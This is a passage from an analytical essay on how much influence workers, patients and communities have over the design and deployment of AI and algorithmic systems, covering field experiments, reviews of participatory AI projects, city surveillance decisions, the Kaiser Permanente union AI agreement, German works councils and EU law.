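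"Performance" here means what the company wanted from its staff. Selling 16% more medicine benefits the company, but whether it benefits patients depends on whether they needed the medicine. Krakowski and colleagues show that a tool fitted to its users can produce more of the output the employer measures. The people outside the firm who are affected by that output had no part in choosing it.

### Better cooperation on safety in Chile

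A much larger experiment, on working conditions rather than tool design, provides unusually strong evidence that involving workers in a problem can help to solve it. In *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*, Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues (2026) studied 12,761 Chilean firms with up to 50 workers each. A safety organisation had visited every firm and sent its manager a long report that was hard to understand. Managers in the treatment group also got a letter urging them to work with their staff on safety, and 20 pamphlets to hand out. The pamphlets described the visit and the safety plan, listed the firm's main risks and invited workers to take part in prevention.

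Accidents per worker fell by 15% a year compared with the control group, and the effect was still there 15 months later. Accidents also became about 10% less severe. These figures include firms whose managers never handed out the pamphlets, so the effect may have been larger in firms that used them. The treated firms did not hire extra staff, but they did more safety training, which probably explains much of the improvement.

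The workers gained information and encouragement but no new decision-making power, so the trial supports cooperation more than shared control. Brahm and colleagues also describe an experiment by Boudreau (2024) that comes closer to shared control because it strengthened formal safety committees on which managers and workers meet as equals. Firms complied better with safety rules and workers visited the on-site clinic less often, apparently because the two sides communicated more.

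In Chile, accidents fell mainly at firms whose managers had also received an email about their firm's safety, such as how its accident record compared with the rest of its industry. The researchers urge caution about this result, but it makes sense. A nurse can explain why a roster is dangerous and still not get it changed if her manager doesn't know how many people made mistakes while working it.

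### Hospital pilots at MIT

The trial that would help most with the nurses' case is only partly under way. *The AI Work Redesign Playbook*, from the MIT Institute for Work and Employment Research, describes pilots with UMass Memorial Health, a Massachusetts hospital group, and SHARE, a union that represents many of its workers. Both help to design, run and evaluate the pilots, which cover jobs such as medical coder, respiratory technician, billing clerk and medical assistant.

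The researchers expect that involving these workers will lead to fuller use of AI tools, better AI skills, and less overload, burnout and turnover, with larger benefits for women and people with caring responsibilities. The institute has not yet announced results that would test these hypotheses. The researchers intend to look at turnover and burnout as well as adoption, so the pilots should be informative. It would help if they published their measures in advance, because the institute favours worker voice and the union is a partner.

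UMass Memorial had already tried something similar on its own. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*, the hospital's emergency department piloted KATE, an AI tool that helps with triage (sorting patients by urgency), and involved nursing leaders and union representatives. Managers regard the overhaul as a success, but it came during Covid-19 surges and a local nursing strike, and after experienced staff had moved to another program. Because so much else was changing, nobody can say how much the tool helped, let alone how much the union's involvement did.

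Hospital staff also have fairly clear views about what they will accept. Kate Kellogg, one of the MIT researchers, finds that clinicians often resist an AI system when they cannot tell where its output comes from. MIT Better World's *At MIT Sloan, Examining How AI Is and Isn't Improving Health Care* describes a system at Mass General Brigham, another Massachusetts hospital group, that detects harmful reactions in cancer patients and highlights the passages in their records that led to each alert. Developers might think of this feature themselves, but those who don't could learn of it from one conversation with a doctor, which would cost much less than building a system that doctors ignore.

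### What participation costs

Participation takes time, and the mixed results for schedules and budgets suggest that projects do not always recover it. The Taiwanese hospital's figures give an idea of the scale. Its software saved eight departments a combined 208 hours a month. Suppose a similar hospital plans to replace its system after five years, over which the system would save 12,480 hours. The hospital asks one nurse from each department to spend two hours a week on the design for six months, delaying the launch by six months.

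Participation uses 416 hours in meetings (8 × 2 × 26) and loses another 1,248 hours of savings through the delay (6 × 208), for a total of 1,664 hours, or about 13% of what the system would have saved. If it takes 500 paid hours to replace a nurse, the hospital recovers those hours by keeping four nurses who would otherwise have left. That seems quite achievable over five years, though the hospital could not know this in advance.

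Three-quarters of the cost in this example comes from the delay. A hospital could avoid much of it by holding the meetings while programmers connect the software to the payroll, or by launching a basic version early and letting nurses revise it. Neither approach would work if the nurses concluded that the hospital should not buy the system, and it is best for the hospital to learn that before paying.

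Workers may also make decisions that benefit themselves at the organisation's expense. *Power to the personnel?* summarises an experiment on awards for good employees, in which managers chose the winners in one group and workers voted in another. Managers rewarded attendance and productivity, while workers rewarded attendance and socialising with colleagues. About 23% of the winners chosen by workers had won before, compared with 7% of those chosen by managers. Workers who voted were also much more likely to say that a winner had shared the bonus with them in return for their vote.

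The experiment involved an award rather than a scheduling tool, and it is reasonable to reward people for being pleasant to work with. Still, the experiment shows what could go wrong if nurses controlled a roster directly. They might trade votes for good shifts, and a nurse with few friends could end up working Christmas. This should be harder if nurses vote on general rules before they know which shifts they will get.

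Well-documented cases of participation making a tool itself worse are hard to find. They may be rare, but companies also have little reason to publish them, and researchers who believe in participation may blame the failure on something else. For example, the UTOPIA project's page-layout system never became a commercial success, which Ehn attributed to a lack of capital. His explanation is plausible, but almost any failed project eventually runs out of money, whatever first went wrong.

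### Does Feenberg win his bet?

Feenberg bets that engineers can usually find designs that serve more people's values without a lasting loss of efficiency. Some of this evidence supports him. The German workers and managers thought they had found such a design, and the Chilean firms had fewer accidents without hiring anyone. The pharmaceutical company sold more when it fitted the work to the people doing it.

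*Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, gives a technical reason for optimism. Most algorithmic management systems optimise for the employer's goals, such as speed and cost, because these are easy to measure. But a designer can also include workers' goals, such as minimum rest periods, preferred colleagues or tasks they would like to learn. CEPS argues that workers have to help set these goals because an employer cannot work them out from its administrative records. It calls the technology "inherently neutral", which Feenberg would dispute, but its advice is close to his. The advice does not settle the bet, though, because adding a goal to a formula does not remove the trade-offs with other goals, as the Taiwanese researchers found when they changed the weights.

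Whether a design loses efficiency may also depend on what one measures. *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* reports a randomised experiment with members of a large delivery riders' union in Asia. When riders could choose orders from a list drawn up by the AI, they delivered more slowly, but profit was higher and they felt more autonomous. The riders did not help design the system, but the experiment suggests that giving workers discretion in how they use one can raise profit even when it slows their work.

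The Chilean trial gives the best clue to when the bet succeeds. Accidents fell mainly in firms that had already taken some safety measures but not all. Firms with very few would have had to make many expensive changes first, and firms with most of them had little left to improve. Feenberg's optimism therefore seems most justified where an organisation is wasting something that better cooperation can recover at little cost. The handmade rosters in Taiwan were probably an example, since they took more time and were less fair. Once a hospital has dealt with such waste, it will again have to choose between paid hours and sleep.

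Cooperation also depends on people staying long enough to benefit from it. In Chile, the letter and pamphlets made no difference in firms with high staff turnover. A hospital that loses many nurses every year has the most to gain from a better roster, but may find it hardest to get one by asking managers and nurses to work together.

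## How much influence do participants in AI projects have?

How much influence participants have depends on which decisions are open to them and who can overrule them. Nurses, for example, can attend every design workshop for a scheduling system and still change nothing that matters to them. Researchers have studied participants' influence by reviewing published projects, questioning developers and reading public agencies' records.

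### What published projects let people decide

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system. It distinguished four degrees of participation. Designers can consult people, include them in discussing set options, work with them on new options, or hand them control of the process. In most of the projects, designers only consulted people.

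All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, for example how the system explains its results. Eight gave them a say in the model, such as which factors it considers or what it optimises, and eight aimed to involve them in deciding the system's purpose. No project let participants rule out AI, because each had begun as an AI project. A hospital that followed the usual pattern would ask its nurses how a rostering app should display shifts, but not how much weight the app should give to free weekends or whether the hospital should buy it.

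Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only three projects kept members of the affected community involved throughout. Of the 68 projects that used surveys, interviews or similar methods to find out what people wanted, 57 asked them only once.

Some projects used stand-ins for the affected people. In some, teachers represented children or actors played patients. Others, such as the food charity project in Pittsburgh, trained a model on each participant's preferences and let the model vote. One researcher who had built such a system told Delgado and colleagues that many participants' priorities changed during the process. A model trained early on would have kept voting according to the old priorities.

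A newer collection, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), looks more encouraging. It maps 131 participatory AI projects and records the stages at which people took part. A project can appear at several stages.

| Stage | Projects | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
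| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Participants rarely work on the model in either collection. The collections differ mainly in participants' role in deciding a system's purpose. Only 10% of the projects in the 2023 review set out to let participants shape it, while 65% of the projects in the atlas involved people in formulating the problem. These figures do not show that participants have gained influence since 2023, because Mushkani admitted a project to the atlas only if public documents described a way for participants to influence decisions, and left out ordinary user testing. Many of the projects in the earlier review would probably not have qualified. Involvement in formulating the problem may also range from setting the goal to attending a meeting about it.

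The atlas has other gaps. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and 71 of the projects are in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Kenya. The evidence for 25 projects received the lowest of three grades. The atlas concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work, so it reveals little about commercial products. Because the information comes from public documents, a project with a well-written account of its participation may look better than one that involved participants more but published less about it.

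### What commercial developers do

Companies build most of the AI that people use, and they have little reason to publish what participants changed. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official advice with commercial practice. Of 29 organisations that publish guidance on responsible AI, 26 recommended involving people to share decision-making power. The researchers also surveyed 130 people who develop AI. Asked why they involved others, 58% said it was to understand people's needs, and 11% said it was to give agency to those the system affects.

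Developers mostly talked to people who might use or buy the product. Typical users took part in 58% of cases. Among respondents, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, as a nurse-scheduling system would affect patients, but only 11% involved any such people.

Involvement usually came late, when people could test a prototype but the company had already decided what it was for. Kallina and colleagues interviewed ten of the respondents, and none had worked out a system's objectives with users or other affected people. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

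For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people, nine of them at companies developing AI. One interviewee said their company funded participation well but, on one project, told the team to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants.

Groves and colleagues conclude that participation gave people no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies. Many interviewees wanted to do more, but participation was expensive, nobody in particular was responsible for it, and publishing the methods could help competitors or invite criticism. It was also hard to run for general-purpose models, because participants had no specific use to discuss.

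These samples are small, and people who agree to an interview about participation probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so ordinary practice may be worse. But Groves and colleagues finished their interviews in January 2023, before Anthropic and OpenAI ran their exercises with about 1,000 people each. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) review 161 studies and find that developers have begun to involve data labellers, users and outside experts, though often with difficulty. Only nine of those studies included anyone from Asia, so little of this evidence concerns Chinese developers.

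Testing a product on customers is acceptable and often improves the product. But a company misleads people if it presents the test as a shared decision.

### Participation-washing and extraction

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", or using the appearance of participation to legitimize decisions that participants could not change. One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed gave the example of a company that talks to some Black people, hears that they think the product is fine, and congratulates itself on being fair.

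Sloane and colleagues trace part of the problem to scale. A software company makes money by selling its product in new places without a matching rise in costs. Participation doesn't get cheaper in the same way, because each place has different people and problems. A company may therefore pay for workshops at the start, when they help it get the product right, and stop paying for them as it expands. If a vendor designs a scheduler with 20 nurses at one hospital and sells it to 200 others, it can truthfully advertise a system designed with nurses, although the nurses at the other 200 had no part in it. They may still benefit, since nurses everywhere dislike a day shift straight after a night shift, but the vendor cannot assume that they would have chosen the same weights.

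People also contribute to AI without being told that they are doing so. Someone who picks out photographs to prove she is human may be labelling training data without pay. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation as work", though it gives her no say in decisions. They want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay people who agree. They also want companies to redesign each consultation for its setting, and to speak of justice only where they have built a genuine, long-term partnership.

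*Power to the People?* focuses more on who profits. It quotes a French poster from 1968 that conjugates "to participate" but ends with "they profit". Its main example is Masakhane, a community of more than 400 people in over 20 countries who work on translation for African languages. They voted on their own agenda and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 languages. But companies with more data and computing power can use what the community shares and keep the revenue. So even if the participants controlled the whole project, which would put them at the top of Arnstein's ladder, they could still lose control of its results.

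Māori speakers in New Zealand guarded against this. In 2018 they recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to give companies the data. They insisted that any technology built with the data must primarily benefit Māori people, and that Māori should build it. *Power to the People?* counts such a refusal as a form of participation.

Speakers who refuse to work with a large company may have to wait longer for good speech recognition. Speakers of African languages may likewise gain from a free translation app even if a foreign company owns it. Because the speakers get something in return, the charge of extraction is about who controls the language tools and who gets the money.

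### Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland

The Māori could refuse effectively because they held data that companies wanted. People who object to a government's AI system usually have nothing as valuable to withhold. Pandey and Saxena (2026) used 22 documents to examine what happened to such objections in three American places in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*.

The "legibility trap" theory draws on James Scott's work on how states simplify society into categories they can administer. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it counts meetings and sorts comments under headings it chose before anyone spoke. Those headings cover a worry about data security but not a demand not to build the system, so that demand tends to drop out of the record even if the officials are sincere.

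Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports suspected child mistreatment to the county's hotline, the tool scores the family's risk. One county document calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings about the project. A separate evaluation lists child welfare staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge among those involved. None of the documents says that families the tool would score took part, or records the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger. People at the meetings did discuss whether the tool would collect new data about families, and the presenters explained that it would not.

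Detroit's police began adding facial recognition to Project Green Light, their video surveillance programme, in 2017. They had signed the contract without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents organised and spoke at several council hearings. In September 2020 one of them, Tawana Petty, objected that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. Council member James Tate explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference to weigh against another.

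The campaign also led to a 2021 ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. But the police can go ahead without the council's approval in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves. Petty predicted that repeated exceptions would make the rule ineffective. After years of campaigning, she said she was "beyond exhausted".

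Oakland went further in 2016, when it set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers after a campaign against a surveillance centre. The council may approve surveillance technology only after it has considered the commission's recommendation and found that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. Pandey and Saxena think Oakland partly escaped the trap because the law allowed a refusal before any particular system came up, the reviewers were independent of the police, the city had to justify the technology, and scrutiny continued every year after approval. Even so, a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to give the commission documents it had requested. The commission had no full-time staff to pursue them.

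### What 22 documents can show

The documents are good evidence of how agencies describe participation. For example, anyone can check that a county document counts meetings without mentioning what people said in them. The documents are weaker evidence of why an agency ignored an objection.

The Detroit case fits the theory badly. Petty's objection is in the record, since Pandey and Saxena quote it from a report by the local radio station WDET, which they include among their public records. The council held a hearing, voted and disagreed with her. Better minutes would not have changed the result if most members wanted to keep the technology. A full transcript might show more debate than a short news report does.

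In Allegheny County, the official papers leave out the objection about poverty, but Pandey and Saxena cite a 2019 study in which affected families raised it. Vaithianathan, who co-wrote that study, was also the first author of the 2017 report on developing the county's models, so the objection reached at least one person close to the project. The omission still matters because a judge or a journalist would probably read the official papers first.

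The theory can also explain almost any record. If a document omits a refusal, the theory holds that the agency filtered it out, and if the document includes one, that the agency reduced it to a preference. Pandey and Saxena say they would be wrong if a single public system let participants hold it to account through good co-design, without outside legal authority. They found no such system. But finding one would test their claim that participants need outside authority, which is separate from their claim about records and more plausible.

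Oakland differs from Detroit less than it appears to. The commission only advises the elected council, which makes the decision, so residents can refuse a technology only through their representatives. Pandey and Saxena do not show that Oakland rejected more technology than Detroit did. The ordinance did require the police to ask permission first, and it gave their opponents grounds to sue. Twenty-five American jurisdictions had passed similar laws by 2021, so researchers could compare how often each has refused a technology and test whether well-organised opponents explain the differences better than the wording of the laws.

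### When is it right to overrule participants?

Participants with little power can still get mistakes corrected. A nurse who tests a prototype for two hours may notice that it doesn't account for her training days, and the developers will probably fix this whether or not she has a vote. Delgado and colleagues interviewed a researcher who defended two-hour sessions as better than nothing. They reply that some participation is worse than nothing, because it can exploit the participants or replace a more serious process. A short session seems harmless if the organisers would otherwise have asked nobody, and if they don't use it to claim the participants' approval.

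Allegheny County's hotline staff could override the tool's recommendations. According to research that Pandey and Saxena cite, the tool alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county took up a report, and the staff reduced it to 9%. This shows that people with discretion over individual cases can change what a system does, even if they had no part in designing it. The smaller disparity does not prove that the staff judged each child's case better.

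Participants should be able to refuse a system, since otherwise the biggest question, whether to use it at all, is decided without them. But participants who refuse are not always right, and their refusal affects other people. If the county had dropped its tool, staff would have kept judging hotline calls without it. Some families would have avoided an unfair score, but some children in danger, who could not have spoken at a hearing, might have gone unnoticed. Tate was also right that crime victims have a stake in policing, although their wanting every available tool does not show that the policing tool in question works.

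An agency may also have a good reason to reject what participants ask for. Dare and Gambrill, who wrote the ethical review of Allegheny County's tool, argued that not using the most accurate measure of risk raises serious ethical problems. A wrong prediction can leave a child with an abusive parent or send investigators to an innocent family. But the objection about poverty remains, because an accurate tool could still send investigators to poor families far more often. The county would also have to explain why the extra protection for children justifies that burden.

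Participants may ask for something illegal or unaffordable, and two groups may ask for opposite things. Participants may also have less authority than the people who overrule them. Detroit's council was elected, for example, so its vote has a legitimacy that a company's decision to ignore a workshop lacks.

### Telling a considered rejection from a sham

If nurses ask a hospital not to use fatigue scores and the hospital uses them anyway, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the managers took the request seriously.

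The timing of a consultation is some evidence of how much influence participants have. Detroit police signed their contract before the public could object, so the later hearings could not affect the original purchase. Before the first meeting, managers who mean to listen can publish a list of the decisions still open and say what evidence would change their minds.

The reasons managers give for rejecting a request from nurses help show whether they considered it. In a considered rejection, the managers describe the request in terms the nurses accept, answer that request rather than an easier one, and give evidence the nurses can check. For example, they could cite figures from a trial in which fatigue scores reduced night-time errors, and the nurses could reply that the trial was too short. A statement that the hospital values its staff's wellbeing would not answer the request. It would also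 help to know whether the managers demanded equally good evidence for the vendor's requests.

A series of decisions shows more about participants' influence than a single decision does. For example, the hospital might grant 30 of the nurses' 40 requests, or 75%. If 30 of the requests were about the app's layout and the hospital granted 29 of those, it granted only one of the ten that would have limited what managers could do. The 75% figure would then be a poor guide to the nurses' influence, though an outsider would still have to read the reasons for the nine rejections, since those requests might all have been bad ideas.

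Such checks require records, and *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that links each contribution to the change it produced and to a test that developers can rerun on later versions. Mushkani designed the ledger after studying documents from four urban AI projects, which mostly described participation in narrative form and rarely linked a contribution to a specific change. Nobody has yet shown that the ledger works in a deployed system.

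A ledger of changes is less useful when participants reject a system outright. If nurses ask the hospital not to deploy a system and the hospital deploys it, there is no change to trace and no test to rerun. The worry about official categories is most convincing here. Yet Pandey and Saxena's remedy also includes better records. They recommend that agencies publish demands not to deploy a system, along with other dissenting testimony. The hospital could record each rejected request in the nurses' own words, with the reason for rejecting it, the name of the manager who decided and a date for reconsidering it. By that date the nurses would have months of real rosters to use as evidence.

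## What makes participation binding?

A hospital that promises to reconsider its nurses' rejected requests can break that promise. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that participation that depends on such a promise has no "teeth". A developer who invites people can also exclude them or decide which of their suggestions count, and people who were never invited can do nothing about being left out. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare this to voluntary ethics guidelines. Every company might be better off if all companies followed the guidelines, but each one gains by leaving the cost to its competitors.

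The comparison works best when participants want something that costs the developer money. A vendor that drops a selling point because nurses object to it may lose the contract to a competitor that never consulted them.

Maas and Moreno Inglés suggest that the law should require each design team to include an independent person trained in involving others. This person would advise on whom to include and check that developers considered what they heard. Developers would have to publish the input and show how they used it, and participants could contest the result. The law would not list the groups to invite, since even two hospitals in the same country may work differently. The proposal leaves open who would hear a participant's challenge and what they could order the developer to do.

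Any arrangement for user participation has to settle who may speak, at what stage, and about which decisions. It is binding only if there are consequences when the developer or employer ignores the participants.

### The Kaiser Permanente agreement

Kaiser Permanente is a not-for-profit American health insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics. In August 2025 it agreed terms on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. Seventeen representatives from each side met six times, for two or three days at a time. The researchers call the agreement a landmark. Kochan is not impartial, because he had earlier presented both sides with his own framework for involving workers, but the three are frank about what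 the agreement lacks.

The agreement relies on a national task force and local teams. The task force, which has five union and five management members, discusses technology that affects at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. More than 3,500 existing "unit-based teams" handle most local projects. In each team, frontline workers and managers from one department meet to improve how they work. The teams are to receive training in innovation and suggest problems that AI might solve. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* (2026) reports that Kaiser is upgrading its project tracker so that the whole organisation can see AI pilots.

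The two sides argued most about when workers should join the process. The unions wanted them involved from "inception", when somebody first defines the problem. Managers doubted that this was feasible, because many parts of Kaiser buy technology separately and some of the information is confidential. They also said several times that Kaiser had to move quickly. Union members replied that tools bought without workers' input caused delays later, when the tools turned out not to suit the work.

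One manager gave another reason for avoiding the word "inception". It is hard to define, so putting it in the contract could lead to many grievances, which are formal complaints that an employer has broken an agreement. The worry was reasonable, since ideas for new tools can start anywhere in a large organisation. But it also shows that workers could have held Kaiser to a binding promise.

The final text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), contains a weaker promise. Employee input "will be incorporated" into a technology's life cycle, which "may include" identifying the problem and designing the solution. The ten-member task force can discuss planned technology, including its use in hiring and discipline, and make recommendations. It has no veto, so nothing in the text would stop Kaiser from using a system that every member opposed.

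The clause on monitoring is firmer. Kaiser must tell the union about any new AI that will monitor productivity or performance, though only "per local practice". Disputes over this follow the procedures in the local contracts. An older agreement on employment and income security still protects workers against layoffs when technology changes. A nurse may therefore have a stronger claim if AI replaces her job than if she dislikes how an AI system runs her ward.

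### How firmly the terms bind Kaiser

American labour law obliges employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but lets them refuse to bargain over many business decisions. Kochan and colleagues place the Kaiser terms among these optional subjects. Kaiser was willing to discuss them because of its long partnership with its unions, but that partnership was soon in trouble. After a five-day strike over pay in October 2025, Kaiser stopped bargaining nationally. The unions' petition *We will not be divided! It's time for a fair contract!* dates the halt to 15 December, while Kaiser Permanente (2026) dates it to January and says the change broke a deadlock. Workers in California and Hawaii then went on strike for about a month.

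The AI terms survived. Kochan and colleagues report that the parties attached them to each local contract and that union members had ratified 52 of these contracts by April 2026. This may help with enforcement, since OFNHP (2026), an Oregon union in the Alliance, told its members they could file grievances over terms that had moved into their local contract.

It is less clear how long the bodies themselves will last. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), an unsigned offer to unions in Oregon and Hawaii, would move optional subjects into a separate "Partnership Addendum". Its examples of these subjects include the unit-based teams and two older task forces, but not the AI task force. The addendum would run until 31 December 2026, and then for as long as the partnership agreement unless the parties agreed on another term. The parties also planned talks on how to rebuild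 the partnership.

Even a secure place in the contract would not give the task force much power. If Kaiser refused to hold the task force's meetings, an arbitrator might order it to. But an arbitrator could hardly order Kaiser to take the task force's advice, because Kaiser never promised to.

The agreement may still make a considerable difference. Union leaders will hear about some systems earlier, and a manager who has to explain a purchase to five of them may choose more carefully. Kochan and colleagues want the executives who buy technology to sit on the task force, because few of them took part in the negotiations. That would make the task force's advice more useful, since it would reach people who can act on it.

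### Who is missing from the table

Kaiser insures 12.9 million people, and the agreement reserves no seat for any of them. Some negotiators did mention that Black patients in particular might fear misuse of their data, and both sides wanted to preserve the "human touch". Nurses and patients often want the same things, such as enough staff at night. But a patient might welcome an AI system that answers her questions at once, while the staff who now answer them fear for their jobs.

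The Alliance also represents only about a quarter of Kaiser's employees. Many of the same systems will affect a second group of unions, but the negotiators did not settle how to include it. Union members also wanted restructured jobs to stay with the unions that already covered them. That is a fair goal for a union, but it does not help people looking for work. An employer that cannot lay off current staff may hire fewer new people instead.

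These reasons support including other groups in the decision, but only weakly support leaving it to management, which does not represent patients or job seekers either. A hospital could reserve seats for patients on the body that reviews systems affecting care, and let nurses decide on weekend shifts. The law can protect outsiders from agreements between workers and management that would harm them, for example by forbidding discrimination in hiring.

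### The Ontario ruling

Kaiser at least wanted an agreement on AI, but unions often face employers who do not. Crystal Braunwarth, a union representative in British Columbia, told Phan Nay for *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (2026) that employers were refusing to bargain over AI because nobody knew what it was yet and it was "moving too fast". Her union, which represents film and theatre workers, already has a contract that defines AI and protects members from some of its effects.

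When a third party settles a labour contract, it can reject the AI protections a union wants. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes a dispute between the union OPSEU and 57 hospitals over a contract for 14,000 employees in allied health and paramedical jobs. Ontario hospital workers may not strike, so a three-member board settles the terms that the two sides cannot agree on. In August 2026 the board refused OPSEU's proposal that hospitals notify it whenever they anticipated using AI.

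The union did not get its new clause, but the board found that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover changes related to AI. A hospital would now find it harder to argue that AI falls outside the contract. The ruling also partly answers the employers in British Columbia, since a clause about technological change in general does not go out of date with each new model.

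The union's proposal was also broad. Hospitals use AI in spam filters and dictation software, and a notice for each of these could make the few important notices easy to miss. A narrower clause might cover only systems that affect schedules, pay, discipline or workload. OPSEU can try again soon, because the contract expires on 31 March 2027.

Some hospital workers have won more through bargaining. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). But a nurse's protection then depends on her union's strength and on what it gave up in return. The Canadian public employees' union CUPE tells its branches that no single AI clause can protect workers and advises them to build up protections over several rounds of bargaining.

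### German works councils

German workers do not have to bargain for all of this. Staff can elect a works council in workplaces with at least five permanent employees. Kochan and colleagues describe works councils as bodies that employers must consult before introducing new technology, but German law requires more than consultation on some matters.

Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement on when the working day starts and ends and how hours are spread over the week, including shift rosters. The employer also needs agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and the courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring. A scheduler that logs who swaps shifts and who calls in sick would probably qualify.

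If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision. The committee has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. If an employer goes ahead without an agreement or a decision, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. The committee may side with the employer, so the council does not have a veto, but the employer cannot ignore the council.

These rights give the council far less than general control over technology. A program that checks drug doses without recording anything about staff might need no agreement. The Act does not cover public or church-run hospitals, which have their own systems of representation. Patients cannot vote for the council, and agency workers can do so only if they are due to stay for more than three months. A nurse who fills in for single nights therefore has no vote on the roster rules.

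Legal power is also of little use to a council that does not understand the software, as the INCODING researchers found at two German companies. Since 2021, German law has made it easier for a council to bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI. Workers at the manufacturing firms in the OECD experiment had help from its researchers.

Employers can fairly object to the delay. A hospital could avoid most of it by launching the software with the old roster's rules and arguing only about the new weights. The two sides could also agree in advance that managers can make urgent changes at once, for example during a flu outbreak, but that each change lapses after 60 days unless the council or the committee approves it.

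### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a workplace has a union, but it requires much less. Maas and Moreno Inglés quote passages in its preamble under which developers should involve outsiders "when relevant" and organisations using AI "could involve relevant stakeholders". This wording lets companies decide whether to involve anyone.

The Act does give employers one firm duty to workers, which is to inform those affected and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A scheduler that uses individual fatigue scores might therefore count, while one that only applies rest rules might not. An employer can be fined for failing to inform its workers, but the duty does not require it to act on their objections. The National Law Review reported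 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for some systems.

Workers who find jobs through an app get more from the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them. Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or making substantial changes to them. These rights could cover a nurse who picks up single shifts through an app, but would not extend to a hospital's permanent nursing staff.

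Aloisi and De Stefano argue that such gaps leave many ordinary employees unprotected. Data protection law does not fill them, because an employer can handle personal data properly and still use it to set unfair schedules or unreasonable targets. They want minimum protections for all workers, including risk assessments, independent human review and a ban on intrusive surveillance. Employers would also remain responsible for software they buy. Above all, they want unions to bargain over whether to introduce a system and how to design it, because workers have no real influence if they learn about the system only shortly before it is installed.

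They hope to see this in the Quality Jobs Act, which is to include a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November 2026, the Act was still a plan. Roxana Mînzatu, the European Commission vice-president responsible for it, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text.

The instruments differ most in what happens when an employer disregards what workers want.

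| Instrument | Who may speak | Stage | Decisions covered | If the employer disregards them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser agreement | Alliance unions and unit-based teams | Potentially from defining the problem onwards | Large technology projects and local ideas | Management can go ahead |
| German works council | Representatives elected by staff | Before introduction and before changes | Working hours and systems that can monitor staff | A committee decides, and a court can stop the system |
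| AI Act | Nobody, though workers must be informed | Before use | High-risk systems | Nothing, if the employer informed them |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers and their representatives | Before major changes and after individual decisions | Automated monitoring and decisions | Workers can demand a human review of decisions about them |

The Kaiser unions may speak about more subjects, and earlier, than a German works council can insist on, but the council has more power over the subjects it controls. A nurse worried mainly about her roster would probably do better with the council, while a nurse with an idea for a tool that nobody has built would do better with a unit-based team.

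### Community and cooperative ownership

All of these instruments restrain the technology's owners. Maas and Moreno Inglés think the people affected might also own it themselves. They draw on the writer Trebor Scholz, who proposes that workers and users run digital platforms as cooperatives, and on the political theorist James Muldoon, who would place ownership at the smallest workable level, from local to global. They admit nobody has a clear plan for achieving this.

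The Māori recordings described earlier are a small-scale example of binding participation. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, collected them and used them to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and a company must accept its terms to use them. The community therefore doesn't have to rely on companies choosing to follow its advice, as it would in a workshop.

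The broadcaster Te Hiku controls only the recordings it holds. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model partly on Māori audio from the internet, without needing Te Hiku's archive. Guarding the recordings protects them from misuse and gives the tribes something to bargain with, but it can't stop a company from building a rival product with other data. People who recorded phrases also have to trust Te Hiku to represent them, much as nurses have to trust their union.

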